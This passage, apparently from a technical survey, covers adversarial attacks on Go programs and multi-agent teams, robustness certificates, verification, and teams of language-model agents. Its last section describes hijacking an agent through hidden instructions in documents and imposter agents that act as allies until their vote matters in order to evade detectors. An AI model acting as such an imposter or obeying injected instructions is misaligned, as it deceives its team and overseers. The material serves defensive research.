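KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, a network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in case that design caused the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries performed against the defended networks.

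| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% figure came from a new kind of attack, and the other figures came from variants of the ring attack. The two adversaries tested at 512 visits needed at most 6% of the computation that went into their victims.

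The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that a ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

The same experiment shows that a failed attack can make a network look robust when it isn't. Three of the adversaries did relatively poorly against the networks they were trained to beat. But the adversary from the last round beat every network in the series, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had done poorly because they got stuck during training.

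These win rates describe particular networks from 2022 to 2024, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies among KataGo's known weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues had suggested a training method called PSRO, in which an agent learns against a growing population of strategies instead of only itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made agents harder to exploit in another two-player game, but a trained exploiter still succeeded in 97% of games against the PSRO strategy for one side and 88% against the strategy for the other.

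Random tests can also miss more of the harm an adversary could do as games get larger. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of an agent's available actions, much like the blockers described earlier. In a family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531 states.

### Attacks on a team of learned agents

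In a cooperative team, an adversary may alter what the agents observe, alter what they do, or take over some of them completely.

If an agent's true observation is o, an observation attack replaces it with some o′ in the set

{o′ : ‖o′ − o‖ ≤ ε},

where the double bars measure the size of the change. The adversary is a player who picks o′ at every step. The state of the world stays the same, but the agent may react to one that does not exist.

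An action attack changes the agent's choice. If π is the mixture of actions that the agent intends and π̂ the adversary's, the agent plays

(1 − ε)π + επ̂.

The adversary thus controls a share ε of the agent's choices. With ε = 1, it has taken over the agent.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, show that a takeover is equivalent to an uncertainty set. Let a be the joint action that the team plans, B the set of compromised agents, and a[B ← u] the same plan with their part replaced by u. The set for state s and plan a is

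U(s, a) = all mixtures of the distributions P(s, a[B ← u]), over every u available to the agents in B.

In the river example, suppose the companies follow a joint plan, but a saboteur controls company 2's plant. When the water is normal and the plan is for both to treat, the saboteur can either treat as planned, which makes high water certain, or discharge, which makes high and low water equally likely. By randomizing between the two, the saboteur can set the chance of high water anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The engineer does not have to guess the size of an error, because the set of possible probabilities follows from what the compromised agents could do.

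The shape of the uncertainty set depends on what the attacker sees. An attacker who sees the team's plan before overriding it can respond to each plan separately, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the team loses nothing by using a deterministic strategy. If the attacker must choose without seeing the plan, the set is s-rectangular and the team may need to randomise. If the two players in the earlier number-matching game are teammates and one is compromised, the team can guarantee only 0 against an attacker who sees the plan, but 0.5 against one who doesn't.

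### Learning who is compromised

Team members usually don't know which of them is compromised. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, have the team maximise

Σ p(θ) × [min over π̂ of V(π, π̂, θ)], summed over the possible cases θ,

where θ states which agent, if any, is compromised, and V is the team's expected reward. The formula averages over who is hostile and takes the worst case over what they do. In their method, the agents replace the prior p(θ) with beliefs that they update from what they observe during the run.

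The experiments used a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle. When each team faced an adversary trained to exploit it, the method did as well as a team told which agents were compromised. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the method's reward was about 6% higher than that of other methods in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

Li, Guo and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the updated beliefs do at least as well as the prior against the worst adversary. The proof assumes that the beliefs converge to the truth. An adversary that behaves exactly like an ally until a decisive moment gives the agents nothing to learn from before then.

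Sun and Wang prove a stronger limit for a team that learns its strategy while under attack and sees only its own plans, the rewards and the states. This example has the same structure as their proof. A team can choose plan x or plan y, and a compromised member has a harmless action and a harmful one. In one world, the harmful action reduces the reward for x from 0.5 to 0 but leaves y at 0.5. In another, it reduces the reward for y to 0 and leaves x at 0.5. During learning, the compromised member always takes the harmless action, whatever the team tells it to do, so the team receives 0.5 every time in both worlds.

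The team's actual results are as good as the best guarantee, but it cannot tell which plan is safe. Whatever it does over K rounds, the total shortfall in what its chosen plans guarantee is at least 0.25K in one of the two worlds, so more data do not help. The bound for Sun and Wang's learning algorithm therefore includes both the shortfall in actual results, which grows only with the square root of K, and the difference between the attack that took place and the worst one possible.

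### Does robustness carry over between attacks?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with 13 perturbations of observations, actions and environments. The tasks involved robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that performed well without perturbations also tended to do well under mild ones, but this link weakened as the perturbations grew stronger. Robustness to altered actions did not reliably predict robustness to altered observations or environments. Robustness to small perturbations of all agents also did not predict robustness to a large perturbation of one.

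Their formal measure of robustness averages over perturbations, so it is not a robust value. For environmental changes, they report the worst of 50 randomly drawn runs. By the sampling bound given earlier, we can be 99% confident that at least 91% of such runs would do at least as well, but up to 9% could do much worse.

In theory, a team that can guarantee a result when an adversary controls one agent can also guarantee it when the adversary only alters that agent's observations. An adversary in full control could make the agent do anything that altered observations could lead it to do. This is consistent with Li, Guo and colleagues' finding that their method resisted noise in one agent's observations without having trained against it. The argument fails if the adversary alters the observations of all agents at once. It also requires a guarantee, which training does not provide, and Li,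 Mao and colleagues cite the same method as still vulnerable to altered observations.

Letting an adversary take control of a teammate can also be too severe a test. If the team needs that teammate, the adversary can refuse to cooperate, which ruins every team equally and doesn't help identify the other agents' mistakes. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some other partner. In a cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with such an adversary. The agent had learned to expect the two cooks to always pass each other clockwise.

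### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Some methods give a guarantee for the network itself. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) use randomised smoothing in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to give a guarantee that covers altered observations. For each decision, a program makes 10,000 copies of an agent's observation and adds random noise to each. The agent then takes the action that the network chooses most often across the copies.

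A small change to the true observation shifts all the noisy copies slightly, so it can change the frequencies of the actions only by a limited amount. Suppose the network chooses the most frequent action with probability at least p₁ and any other with probability at most p₂. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no change of length less than

d = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

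can alter the decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, d is about 0.13. The whole team's limit at that step is the smallest d among its certified agents.

Each certificate relies on samples, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of certificates, as with the intervals estimated from river data. For decisions at a single step, Mu and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. This is a weaker guarantee than one that all the certificates are correct.

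The program bounds the reward of a whole run by searching a tree of possible runs. Where it cannot certify an agent's decision, it follows both the most frequent action and the second most frequent. The table shows results for teams trained with a method called VDN, next to their reward under an actual attack of the same size.

| Game | Agents | σ | Certified change | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
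|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers | 2 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Switch | 4 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Switch | 4 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |

The certified rewards are close to the rewards under the attack, so if the certificates are right, no attack of that size could lower the reward much further. In the Switch game, more noise allowed larger changes but lowered the reward.

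However, the published algorithm has a gap when agents have three or more actions. For an uncertified decision, it ensures only that the two most frequent actions together keep a probability of at least 0.5. After an attack, those two might each have probability 0.3 while a third action has 0.4. The smoothed agent would then take the third action, which the search did not cover.

The method works with networks of any size, because it only needs to run them. But the tree can grow quickly, since every uncertified agent can double the number of branches at each step. With four such agents, five steps can produce about a million runs. The search can discard branches early only if rewards are never negative. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids the tree for a single agent by treating the total reward of each noisy run as one sample and certifying the average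 of these totals. Neither certificate applies if an adversary takes over an agent or the environment differs from the one in the tests.

### Exact verification of small networks

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify teams of neural agents without sampling. These agents may have memory, as recurrent networks do, and may see only part of the state. The environment model gives a set of possible next states for each state and joint action, with no probabilities. The system satisfies a property only if every path does, so the environment acts as an adversary. An engineer can include a hostile agent by adding the results of all its possible actions to the set.

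The method applies to networks built from piecewise-linear units. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A 0-or-1 variable can record which case applies, and everything else is a linear constraint. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and violate the property. If there are none, the property is proved for the model.

Two agents with 64 ReLU units each, running for ten steps, need up to 1,280 of these variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. Hosseini and colleagues reduce the solving time by first computing a range for every quantity, which often shows which case applies. Computing ranges is fast but imprecise. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Such ranges can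 prove that a system is safe, but they may also raise false alarms, which the exact solver can resolve.

The problem is decidable for properties with a time limit. Without one, no algorithm can solve it in every case, but two techniques often help. A path that returns to an earlier state, including the agents' memory, can repeat forever, so finding one can disprove a property in finite time. To prove safety, the method looks for a set of safe states that contains the starting states and that no step can leave. In tests on standard environments with one or more agents, it was faster than earlier methods in every case, by up to a factor of ten.

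Another option is to verify a simpler substitute. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) trains decision trees to imitate a team's networks and verifies the trees. In simulations, the original networks differed from the verified results by less than 0.6 percentage points. The proof covers only the trees, and the simulations could miss rare states in which the trees and networks disagree.

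*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) adds an opponent with its own strategy. The two agents perceive a continuous environment through learned neural networks and choose actions by conventional rules.

### Teams of language-model agents

Language models increasingly work in teams, and an attacker may control one member, for example through instructions hidden in a document it reads. Model checking such a team requires a model of the team whose states might record the task, the agents' memory and the tools they have used. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes two tools that start from such models. AgentProof checks the graph of a planned workflow against safety rules. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from records of past runs and warns when the estimated risk is high. If no member was hostile in those runs, the chain's probabilities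 may not hold when one is.

Coalition guarantees have received less attention. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) finds no earlier work that uses strategic logics such as ATL to check whether language-model agents follow negotiation protocols. It instead checks individual messages as the system runs, which takes less computation but proves nothing about future messages. Sun and Wang's theorems cover hostile team members, but only for games with finitely many states, so they apply to a language-model team only as far as such a game describes it.

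Other researchers measure how teams of agents cope with malicious members at run time. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested teams of seven with one to six malicious agents. The classical bound for agreement, n > 3f, allows only two faulty agents in a team of seven. But on school mathematics problems, the teams coped with up to six in most network layouts.

This does not refute the bound, because the bound covers the most harmful behaviour possible and the experiment used particular malicious agents. The task also differs. An honest agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and ignore six others that give wrong answers, but it cannot work out alone what order a general gave to someone else.

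The bounds also assume that honest agents follow their instructions correctly, but language models make mistakes even without an attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both mistaken and malicious agents as Byzantine, because the other agents cannot tell them apart. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical guarantees do not carry over to agents with random outputs, and cites a proof by Jo and Park that such agents need new verification methods.

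Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and two are malicious and always vote for the wrong answer. If the five honest agents are always right, so is the majority. If each honest agent errs independently with probability 0.1, the majority is right when at least four of the five are right, which has probability 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92. If all five run the same model and always err together, the probability is 0.90. If all seven agents were honest, independent errors would give 0.997, but shared errors would still give 0.90, so adding more copies of the same model would not help.

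Some designs weight agents' votes by reputation, such as the one described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). An attacker can defeat such a scheme by behaving well until its vote matters, the difficulty Sun and Wang identified. Testing detectors poses the same problem as testing Go programs. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) presents a benchmark in which teams of language models, including one imposter, play chess. It evolves the imposter's strategies because realistic, adaptive attacks are needed to expose weak detectors.
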